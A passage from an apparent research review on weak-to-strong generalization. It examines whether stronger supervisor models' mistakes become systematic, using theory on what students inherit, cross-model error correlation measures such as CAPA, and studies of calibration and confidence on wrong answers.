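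The target is scaled so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. The student's error then can't be smaller than the square of the supervisor's, so the student keeps at least a tenth of the supervisor's error if that error is 0.1, and at least a hundredth if it is 0.01. When the target consists of a single pattern and the supervisor is large enough to learn it, stopping the student's training at the right time brings its error within a constant factor of this limit. If training continues indefinitely, the student copies its supervisor completely.

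A supervisor that is too small to learn the pattern leaves the student with an error that remains no matter when training stops. Oliveira and Paquette conclude that a student can suppress its supervisor's variance but cannot recover what the supervisor could not represent. If so, the errors of the smallest supervisors are the hardest to remove, contrary to the shift hypothesis.

The result is less regular when the target combines a dominant simple pattern with a faint complex one. Suppose inputs have $d$ dimensions, the simple pattern has degree two, like a product of two inputs, and the complex one has degree four and carries about $1/d$ of the target's variance. For large $d$, Oliveira and Paquette's formulas imply the following for a student that stops at the best time:

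| Supervisor's neurons | What the supervisor has learned | Share of its error that survives |
|---|---|---|
| $d^{1.5}$ | Neither pattern | Nearly all |
| $d^{2.5}$ | The simple pattern, roughly | Very little |
| $d^{3.5}$ | The simple pattern, well | Nearly all |
| $d^{4.5}$ | Both patterns | Very little |

Between the second and third rows, the share rises as the shift hypothesis predicts. The supervisor has become so good at the simple pattern that most of its remaining error comes from the complex one, which it can't represent and so can't teach. A larger supervisor learns the complex pattern too, and the share falls again. An experiment that covered only part of this range could find a shift, the reverse, or no change.

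These formulas use an approximation that Oliveira and Paquette have not proved for these networks, though it agreed well with simulations of up to 28 dimensions. Finding the best stopping time requires correct labels, as it did in the experiments by Burns and colleagues.

The amount of data can also limit what the student learns. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student that have the same features and are trained the same way, until they fit their labels exactly. The student improves only with an intermediate number of labels from the supervisor. With too few, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it inherits the supervisor's noise. They cite large 2025 experiments with language models in which adding more labels from the supervisor eventually removed the student's advantage. The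 linear models in *What Makes a Strong Model?* have a related limit. They learn a direction only if it is stronger than a threshold, which falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

Whether an error is learnable depends on the supervisor, the student, the number of labels and the length of training. An error can therefore be learnable in one training run but not in another, even with the same two models.

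### Mistakes that are costly to copy

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows that, in classification, a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes if it can't fit them without making additional errors elsewhere. This result requires neither squared loss nor a linear student.

The argument uses neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of one text. The student must be robust on average, meaning it usually gives neighbours the same answer. A large set of mislabelled inputs must also have a large set of correctly labelled neighbours, a property Lang and colleagues call expansion.

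Suppose a student gives the same answer to ten paraphrases of a question. If the supervisor mislabels two of them, the correct answer contradicts only two labels while the supervisor's wrong answer contradicts eight, so training favours the correct answer. If the supervisor mislabels eight, training favours the wrong answer.

Students differ in which inputs they treat as neighbours. Lang and colleagues describe a supervisor that labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can reproduce this rule exactly by giving weight only to those two words. A student trained on the same labels but using SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, learned to correct some of the rule's mistakes and did reasonably well on reviews that contained neither word.

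Lang and colleagues object to treating such labels as noisy, because no random process corrupts them. Any averaging happens because the student groups inputs together.

Their condition is compatible with a shift from random to systematic errors, but doesn't imply one. A weak supervisor that mislabels two in every ten paraphrases of every question passes on none of its mistakes to the student described above. A better supervisor that mislabels every paraphrase of just 5% of questions passes on all of its mistakes. Lang and colleagues tested whether expansion holds in real data, but did not study how it changes as supervisors grow stronger.

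### Squared error and wrong answers

Most of these results assume squared loss and a student that is linear in fixed features. Researchers often justify the second assumption with evidence that fine-tuning changes a large model so little that it behaves approximately like a linear one. When fine-tuning creates new features, a student could learn to represent a mistake that it couldn't represent before training, and the projection $P$ would no longer be fixed.

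The use of squared loss matters more for the shift hypothesis, because that hypothesis concerns wrong labels. In the example with the noisy cue, the first student predicts $0.6y$, so its only remaining error is that its predictions are too small in magnitude. If the task were to say whether $y$ is positive, and $y$ and $\zeta$ followed bell curves as Xue and colleagues assume, the supervisor would be right about 78% of the time and the student almost always. The student therefore inherits 40% of the supervisor's squared error but practically none of its wrong answers. The same holds for weaker cues, given enough data. The falling share in that example may not appear when researchers count mistakes instead of measuring squared error.

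This also affects the hypothesis's starting point, a supervisor close to guessing. Suppose correct labels are 1 or −1 and the supervisor chooses between them by coin toss. Its average squared error is 2. A student that averages these labels learns to answer 0, which halves the error to 1, but its answers give no more information about the correct labels than the supervisor's did.

### When to expect a shift

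The student-relative view predicts no shift from random to systematic errors when the supervisors' features are subsets of the student's and the student trains fully on plenty of data. Suppose the correct answer is $a+b$, where $a$ depends on features that both models have and $b$ on features that only the student has. If the two sets of features are uncorrelated, a well-trained supervisor predicts $a$, so its error is $-b$. The student can learn this error and any noise in the supervisor's estimate of $a$, so it inherits both. Giving the supervisor more features reduces its error, but the share that the student can learn stays at 100%.

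This case may be common in practice. A large model from the same family as its supervisor, trained on similar text, probably detects most of what the supervisor detects. Any difference in how much it copies would then have to come from early stopping, limited data or the way it groups inputs.

A shift from random to systematic errors is more likely if small supervisors can already do the task but rely on cues that the student lacks or learns slowly, while larger ones rely on features that the student learns early. The supervisors' errors would also have to come mainly from noisy training, because if a supervisor just makes fewer errors as it grows, the student tends to have fewer to copy.

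Researchers could test this view directly by training several students with different features on the same series of supervisors. If the pattern depended only on the supervisors, the share of copied mistakes should rise or fall for all the students together. If it also depends on what each student can learn, the share could rise for one student and fall for another.

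## Whether different models make the same mistakes as they become more accurate

Comparing the mistakes of existing models takes much less compute than training several students on a series of supervisors, because leaderboards publish the answers that hundreds of models gave to the same questions. If capable models err mainly where a plausible rule fails, as the shift view holds, different strong models should often make the same mistakes, while weak models' mistakes should have little in common.

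### Measuring shared mistakes

Two models that are each right 95% of the time get the same result on at least 90% of questions, even if they never fail on the same one. Error consistency, which Goel and colleagues took from earlier research on image classifiers, corrects for this. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and their mistakes are independent, we would expect this share to be

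$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2).$$

Error consistency is the observed excess, divided by the largest excess possible:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 0 if the models make mistakes independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. The table shows its value for two invented pairs of models.

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 60% | 85% |
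| Both right or both wrong | 70% | 87% |
| Expected from accuracy alone | 52% | 74.5% |
| Error consistency | 0.375 | 0.49 |
| Share of one model's mistakes that the other also makes | 62.5% | 57% |

The stronger pair has the higher error consistency, although its models share a smaller fraction of their mistakes. For two models with the same error rate $e$ and error consistency $k$, the shared fraction is $e+k(1-e)$, which includes the overlap that arises by chance when both models are often wrong. Researchers who report that mistakes grow more alike mean more alike than expected by chance, and the shared fraction may be shrinking at the same time.

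Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gave and how sure it was. Goel and colleagues therefore designed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which uses the same formula for $k$ but redefines both of its ingredients. For $N$ questions, where question $x$ has $m_x$ options and the models give option $o$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$,

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o),\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\frac{1}{m_x-1}.$$

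Here $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option. The observed part is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers from its own probabilities. The expected part assumes each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

Unlike error consistency, CAPA does not count two models as agreeing when they choose different wrong answers, and it gives a narrow preference for an answer less weight than a firm one. Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two yes-or-no questions, where the correct answer is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. One model gives "yes" probabilities of 90% and 80%, and the other gives 70% and 60%. Both models get the first question right and the second wrong, so their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is only 0.21.

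CAPA can also rise simply because models become more confident, even if they are no more alike. Two identical models that assign 60% probability to the right answer on every yes-or-no question have a CAPA of 0. If they instead both assign 90% to the same answer each time, and that answer is right on 60% of questions, their CAPA is 0.63. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers, whereas what matters for safety is whether models fail together.

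### The trend on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data came from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's provided answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's HELM provided answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options.

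| Same wrong option when both models err | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| If both picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33% |
| Average over all pairs | 42% | 60% |
| Fitted: both models one standard deviation below average accuracy | 39% | 52% |
| Fitted: both models of average accuracy | 40% | 60% |
| Fitted: both models one standard deviation above | 45% | 74% |

The fitted figures come from the paper's regression and apply to models from different developers. On Hugging Face, the regression also controls for architecture, size and generation. More accurate models agree more on their mistakes, but on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreement hardly changes in the lower half of the accuracy range. The researchers chose the Hugging Face models from the 500 most accurate, so none is close to guessing. The trend on HELM is steeper, but the regression for HELM controls only for the developer,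 because many developers don't publish their models' architecture or size.

Undisclosed relationships between models could account for some of the agreement. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

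Goel and colleagues studied 130 models, also from Hugging Face's leaderboard, so the two studies are not fully independent. They used 11,828 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and 23 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with other developers' models in its group. CAPA rose clearly with accuracy in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most of the reasoning tasks.

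Growing confidence doesn't explain all of this rise, because the rise also appeared when only each model's top answer was counted, and in plain error consistency. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, stayed flat, with a lot of scatter. More accurate models should look closer on this measure simply because they put more probability on the same right answers, so the flat result is slight evidence against the trend. But more confident models also look further apart whenever they disagree, which could hide a real convergence.

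The rise was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The untuned Falcon3-7B had a CAPA of 0.04 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.02 with a Mistral model of similar size. For the tuned versions, the figures were 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. If so, the trend reflects instruction tuning as well as capability, and it might not appear in a series of supervisors that all had the same training.

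Most newer studies confirm that models share mistakes but haven't retested the link to accuracy. A possible counterexample is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which scored models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated. The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This is weak evidence against a trend across more than a hundred models, because it comes from a single pair of strong models and a different kind of measure, on which the weaker models scored near the top of the scale.

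### Hard questions and tempting answers

Models can share mistakes simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each right on 65% of the easy half of a test and 55% of the hard half, and their mistakes on any given question are independent. Their error consistency is 0.01. Two stronger models are each right on all of the easy half and 60% of the hard half, again independently. Their error consistency is 0.25, even though their remaining mistakes are as random as before and a student with enough similar questions could average them all out.

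Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explains the similarity by grouping questions by how many models answered them correctly. CAPA was about the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight increase on the hardest questions. If difficulty were the whole explanation, we would expect models to be much less similar when compared on equally hard questions. But they averaged over all five accuracy groups, so the check doesn't show whether similarity still rises with accuracy when difficulty is held fixed.

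In a smaller experiment, difficulty explained nearly everything about which questions models got wrong. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gave 24 models 500 MMLU questions, each with its options in four different orders, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right every time. It then fitted a statistical model in which each language model has one level of skill and each question its own difficulty. Only a marginal pattern was left over, and most of it seemed to come from near-duplicates such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. The test could easily have missed a pattern, since it detected a simulated second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time. It also considered only whether answers were right, not which wrong option a model chose.

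Some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one wrong option on each question attracted 75% of the wrong answers and the other two attracted 15% and 10%, two models that chose independently would still agree on 60% of their joint mistakes, which is the average on HELM. Agreement can then rise with accuracy, because strong models rarely fail on ordinary questions and most of their joint mistakes are on trick questions, where one wrong option is especially tempting. Suppose that models agree on a third of their joint mistakes on ordinary questions and 80% on trick questions, and that a test has equal numbers of both. Weak models that fail on 60% of each kind agree 57% of the time when both are wrong. Strong models that fail on 10% of the ordinary questions and 50% of the trick questions agree 78% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that more accurate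 models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct.

This objection weakens the claim that models are converging. It does less to weaken the view that supervisor errors shift from random to systematic, because that view doesn't depend on models influencing or resembling one another. If, for whatever reason, a stronger supervisor's mistakes are concentrated on questions with one tempting wrong answer, its labels on those questions will lean toward that answer. The student may then learn the mistake, if it can tell what such questions have in common.

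Tieman and Markou measured how much agreement between models remains after accounting for tempting wrong answers. They put each question from ten benchmarks to 38 models five times. For every pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Agreement within pairs exceeded this baseline by roughly 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The baseline doesn't account for difficulty, because it assumes that the two models fail on unrelated questions, so part of the 0.14 may come from both models failing on the same hard questions.

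The questions can't account for all of the excess, because it also varied between pairs of models that answered the same questions. Tieman and Markou measured the similarity of the models' free-form writing using a file-compression program, which detects shared sequences of characters. The excess fell from 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing to 0.09 for the least similar, and the decline remained after they adjusted for the models' accuracy.

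Errors in the answer key can also make models appear to share mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and found that they often chose the same wrong option, though the sample was too small for firm conclusions. On one question, the official answer was B and all four models answered D. If 3% of a test's official answers are wrong and models give the true answer to those questions, those questions make up 7.5% of the apparent mistakes for a model that scores 60%, but 30% for a model that scores 90%. More accurate models would therefore seem to share more of their mistakes, when on these questions they share the correct answer.

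### Shared mistakes on open questions

Models also share mistakes when a question includes no tempting wrong answer. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to estimate 529 quantities, from tiny to astronomically large. They measured errors in powers of ten and averaged about 350 answers from each model to each question, which removed most of the chance variation. The correlation between models' average errors was 0.60 to 0.69, even after the researchers subtracted a bias that all the models shared.

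That shared bias follows a simple rule that a student could easily learn. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, switching at around two million for a typical model. But the bias explained only about 17% of the variation in a typical model's average errors, and the four largest models were not clearly more or less prone to it than the rest. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not establish where the remaining shared errors come from. They ruled out wrong reference answers as the main source, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspicious answers changed the errors shared across models by only about 5%.

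Correlations between models' errors are harder to interpret when the answers they are scored against are noisy. In a third dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 20 models rated how well people's résumés fitted job descriptions, and the differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65 for a typical pair. Any quirk in a human rating affects both models' measured errors. If the human ratings are as noisy as each model's independent errors, this alone produces a correlation of 0.5. The same problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions. An event that no one could have foreseen gives every forecaster a similar error. However, the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, so unforeseeable events probably don't explain all of the correlation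 between the models.

### What the weakest models have in common

If the shift hypothesis is right, the weakest models should make unrelated mistakes. Goel and colleagues included models as small as Pythia-160m, which has 160 million parameters. On the whole, the least accurate models made the least similar mistakes. This fits the hypothesis, but mistakes can differ between models without being random.

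Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest Llama model in Ali's experiment, answered "A" in 81% of its replies to the questions in their original order. It did well when "A" was correct and worse than random guessing when another letter was correct. This preference alone produced the largest pattern in the 24 models' results apart from overall skill, and the pattern stayed with the letter "A" when Ali reordered the options.

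Now suppose another small model answers "D" whenever it is unsure. When both models are unsure, they would never choose the same wrong option, so they would agree less often than if they guessed at random. Comparing them would make their errors look like noise, although a student could learn either model's pattern.

Weak models may also agree less because their own answers are less stable, as *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found when it compared Qwen3 models of six sizes on rephrased questions. A model that changes its answer when a question is reworded can't reliably match another model, even if both tend to make the same mistake.

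### From shared mistakes to a supervisor's labels

Many weak-to-strong experiments use tasks with only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. The measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* would then be 100% for every pair, and the high rates of agreement found on tasks with more options have no equivalent. In the formula for CAPA, $m_x-1$ equals 1, so with hard labels CAPA becomes identical to error consistency. The models' errors can then differ only in which questions they get wrong, and this is what differences in difficulty distort most.

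Even when models do share a mistake, a student may not learn it from its supervisor. Suppose ten models have read the same faulty web page and all give the wrong birth year for a minor composer. Nothing in the other questions predicts this mistake, so a student can't learn it as a general pattern from its training labels. The student may still make the mistake if it has read the same page. In that case, the same model trained on correct labels for other questions would probably make it too, and the mistake would lower the strong ceiling as well as the student's score.

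Supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments also differ from the models on leaderboards. They are often small models from one family, fine-tuned on the same data, whereas leaderboards compare general-purpose models from many companies, which mostly answer from a prompt. If the shared setup removes biases specific to each model, such as favouring one answer letter, weak supervisors' mistakes could be more alike than those of weak leaderboard models. The shared training data could also make mistakes more alike at every model size, leaving less room for their similarity to change with accuracy.

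The retraining experiment by Zhou and colleagues allows a rough comparison. The overlap between two runs of RoBERTa-large converts to an error consistency of 0.51 to 0.80 on BoolQ, QNLI and WiC, and 0.18 on COPA. But these runs share an architecture and all their earlier training, so classifiers from different families would probably agree less.

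## Whether stronger supervisors are more confident when they are wrong

If supervisors become more confident in their mistakes as they improve, each remaining mistake could do more harm when labels are soft, and methods that keep only confident labels would remove fewer of these mistakes.

### Confidence and calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the answer it chooses. Researchers read it from the model's output probabilities, estimate it from how often the model repeats an answer, or ask the model to state a number. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the questions it answers with 80% confidence. To measure departures from this, researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

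$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}(b)$ and $\text{conf}(b)$ are their accuracy and average confidence. An ECE of 0.2 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average, in either direction.

To measure whether a model is less confident when it is wrong, which ECE does not show, researchers compute the AUC (also called AUROC) of its confidence. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

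### How a soft label passes on a mistake

Suppose the right answer to a question is "no", but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of $q$. The student gives "yes" a probability of $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its internal score for "yes". The cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=p-q.$$

Each training step therefore pushes $z$ up in proportion to $q-p$. If the student is undecided, with $p=0.5$, a label of 0.95 pushes it towards the wrong answer with a strength of 0.45, nine times the 0.05 from a label of 0.55. Rounding both labels to 1 makes the push 0.5 in either case.

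Losing this difference can hurt or help. Suppose the student can't tell three questions apart, and the answer to all three is "no". If the supervisor gives "yes" probabilities of 55%, 55% and 5%, the student learns the average, 38%, and answers correctly, whereas rounding would make two of the three labels wrong. If the probabilities are 95%, 30% and 30%, the average is 52% and the student answers wrongly, whereas rounding would make two of the labels correct. Soft labels help when the supervisor has low confidence in its mistakes, and can do harm when it is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers.

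Hard labels can preserve uncertainty indirectly, through how often each answer appears among similar questions. When Khan and Misri added wrong labels to their training data, the student's average confidence fell below its accuracy in every run, even though all the labels were hard.

The choice between soft and hard labels may also matter little. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies linear models with a supervisor that is barely better than guessing. The student can reproduce this supervisor exactly, yet under some conditions it becomes almost perfectly accurate given enough hard labels. On yes-or-no tasks, replacing these labels with real-valued scores would change only constants in the result, but Wu and Sahai consider scores more valuable when each item has several labels.

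### Confident mistakes without miscalibration

A supervisor can become more confident in its mistakes while remaining perfectly calibrated. In the table, the weaker supervisor's confidence is always 0.60, and the stronger one's is 0.95 on half the items and 0.75 on the rest.

| | Weaker supervisor | Stronger supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Average confidence on mistakes | 0.60 | 0.78 |
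| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Out of 100 items, the stronger supervisor makes 2.5 mistakes at 0.95 and 12.5 at 0.75, which average 0.78. In general, a calibrated supervisor with accuracy $a$ and confidence $c$ has an average confidence on mistakes of

$$a-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(c)}{1-a}.$$

On a yes-or-no task, a calibrated supervisor that is close to guessing must have confidence near 50% on everything, including its mistakes. As its accuracy rises, it becomes more confident in its mistakes unless its confidence also varies enough across items. For example, a supervisor that is certain and right on 94% of items and 50% confident on the other 6% is 97% accurate, but it is only 50% confident whenever it is wrong.

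More confident mistakes don't necessarily make a supervisor a worse teacher. In 100 labels, the stronger supervisor makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the weaker one, but those mistakes together push an undecided student towards wrong answers slightly more, by 4.3 compared with 4.0. However, its correct labels push the student towards right answers by a total of 30.8, compared with 6.0 for the weaker supervisor. The danger is that the mistakes can be concentrated in a recognisable group of items. A supervisor can be right on 95% of the items it labels with 95% confidence and still be wrong on every item of some small type among them.

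### Base models

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites two older findings that seem to conflict. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that calibration improves with scale. Lexin Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models are more capable yet give confident wrong answers. The example above shows that both can be true of the same models.

Newer results depend on how developers trained the models. A base model has only learned to predict text, without the instruction tuning that turns it into a chat model. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested base and chat models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Nearly all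 base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, and their calibration error was unrelated to their accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through the training loss. If a model were 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence on them would reduce the loss, so training should already have made this simple correction. The argument fails when a model reasons before answering, because it can't predict at the start how likely it is to reach each answer. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the next.

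If base models stay calibrated as they improve, their average confidence must rise with their accuracy. Their confidence on mistakes probably rises too, though the study doesn't report it separately.

### Chat models

Further training often breaks this calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and chat versions of six models on MMLU. Its ECE figures include the probabilities of all four answer letters, not just the chosen one.

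| Model | ECE, base version | ECE, chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The larger chat model was better calibrated in every family. *BAS* (2026) likewise found a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in larger models, with wide variation. Larger models can be better calibrated without being more cautious. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) asked eleven chat models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for one family on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

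| Qwen2.5 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 33.7% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.02 | 0.66 |

The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both tasks in the study. Calibration improved with size because larger models were more accurate, while even the smallest models stated high confidence. The smallest models had an AUROC near 0.5, so they must have stated about as much confidence in their mistakes as in their right answers. This contradicts the idea that very weak supervisors are less confident when they are wrong, at least for chat models that state their confidence.

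The strongest chat models make confident mistakes too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six developers stated a confidence of at least 80 for 120 of 167 wrong answers, and below 50 for only 15. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that errors by gpt-6-luna and gpt-6-sol were most common in the highest range of confidence. Clef, another model tested, made only 10% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more, so progress does not inevitably bring confident mistakes. Some confident mistakes are about facts the model knows. In *HACK* (2025), models had high certainty in 9% to 43% of their errors on known facts, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found such errors in larger and instruction-tuned models as well.

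Studies disagree about whether larger models are better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), the AUROC of a score based on hedging and checking in the model's reasoning rose from 0.77 for a 4-billion-parameter model to 0.84 for one with 120 billion. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found no systematic dependence on size across five models. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports that scale often helps, but not always, and that AUROC can be close to chance even when ECE is low.

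Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) measured it in two ways for the same Qwen3 models on mathematics. When confidence was the number the model wrote, AUROC fell from 0.69 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.64 at 8 billion. When it was an average of the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.77. The second measure is closer to a soft label, because it doesn't depend on which number the model happened to write.

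### Fabrication in longer answers

Chakrabarti's own experiments, from July 2026, examined false claims in long answers. In the Qwen3 family, the share of supported claims over whole answers rose from 37% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 75% for the largest (32 billion). The estimated share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer fell from 63% to 11%, but the relative increase in that share by the end of the answer grew from 14% to 153%. The title, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, refers to this increase within answers.

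Chakrabarti also measured how far each model's word probabilities diverged from those of a stronger model, which shows where the two models disagree rather than how sure a supervisor is of a label. The closest result to a measure of confidence on errors is semantic entropy, which is how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. For the first unsupported claim in a run of them, semantic entropy fell from 0.37 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the 8-billion-parameter model, with a small rise in between. Larger models thus varied less when they were wrong, but they may also have varied less on supported claims, for which there are no matching figures.

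### Fine-tuned classifiers

Results for chat models may not apply to supervisors fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning on correct answers uses the same loss as training a base model. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that this fine-tuning gave better calibration than reinforcement learning, which left models overconfident. However, in *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), calibration was worse after the last round of fine-tuning than after the first in 110 of 216 comparisons, though the difference was significant in only two.

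In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models (the Pythia models had 70 million to 1 billion parameters) to predict which of two responses people considered less harmful, and measured their calibration. Larger models tended to have a higher expected calibration error (ECE), the opposite of the trend in chat models, possibly because the larger models fitted the 4,000 training examples so closely that their confidence no longer reflected their accuracy on new ones. When the same student was trained with larger supervisors, its accuracy rose, while its ECE first fell and then rose.

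They also proved that a student's calibration error approaches its supervisor's as the student imitates it more closely. On yes-or-no tasks, the two ECEs differ by at most

$$\sqrt{1-e^{-D}},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models' predictions. This limit is loose in practice. A divergence of only 0.01 still allows a difference of 0.10, about twice the ECE of the smallest supervisors.

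These results don't settle whether stronger supervisors are more confident when wrong, because a higher ECE can come from too little confidence as well as too much. The experiment also included no supervisors with accuracy near chance, since even the smallest Pythia and GPT-2 models were right more than 90% of the time.

None of these studies reports confidence on errors across a full range of supervisor sizes in a weak-to-strong experiment. Measuring it would take little extra work, because researchers already have the supervisors' soft labels and the correct answers. They could compare the average confidence on wrong labels with the value predicted by the formula for calibrated supervisors. If the measured and predicted values rose together, higher accuracy would explain the change. If measured confidence rose above the prediction, stronger supervisors would be growing overconfident.

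### Keeping only the confident labels

For the two invented supervisors above, keeping only the more confident half of the labels would raise the stronger one's label accuracy from 85% to 95%. It would not change the weaker one's accuracy, because that supervisor's confidence is always the same.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tested such filters on real supervisors. It kept the same number of labels each time, chosen at random or by one of several scores. One score was the probability the supervisor assigned to its answer, and another was the confidence it stated. A third came from a probe, a small network that used the supervisor's internal activations to predict whether its label was correct. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the largest student in each of two model families.

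| Task and supervisor | Random choice | Output probability | Stated confidence | Probe | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, OLMo2-1B | 74.7 | 75.1 | – | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge questions, Qwen3-0.6B | 86.0 | 85.7 | – | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-1B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 38.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On knowledge questions, filtering by output probability changed the eight students' accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.4 points. Giving the supervisor five solved examples first made filtering more helpful, with gains of 0.4 to 3.2 points over random choice. In chess, filtering by output probability without the solved examples helped seven of the eight students, usually by one to three points. Filtering by stated confidence made four of the five students of Qwen3-0.6B worse.

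The probe did better, so the supervisors' activations contained information about their mistakes that was not reflected in their confidence. But training the probe requires correct labels from a related task, and the probe also selected easier chess puzzles. To test the effect of difficulty, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose equally easy puzzles without selecting for correct labels. The puzzles' difficulty explained most of the gain for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and none of it for one with 14 billion.

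In one part of the study, a student with 8 billion parameters learned mathematics from Qwen3 supervisors with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Filtering by output probability instead of choosing at random changed the student's score by −0.4, −0.5 and +0.5 points, respectively. These differences are too small to show that confidence becomes more or less useful as supervisors improve.

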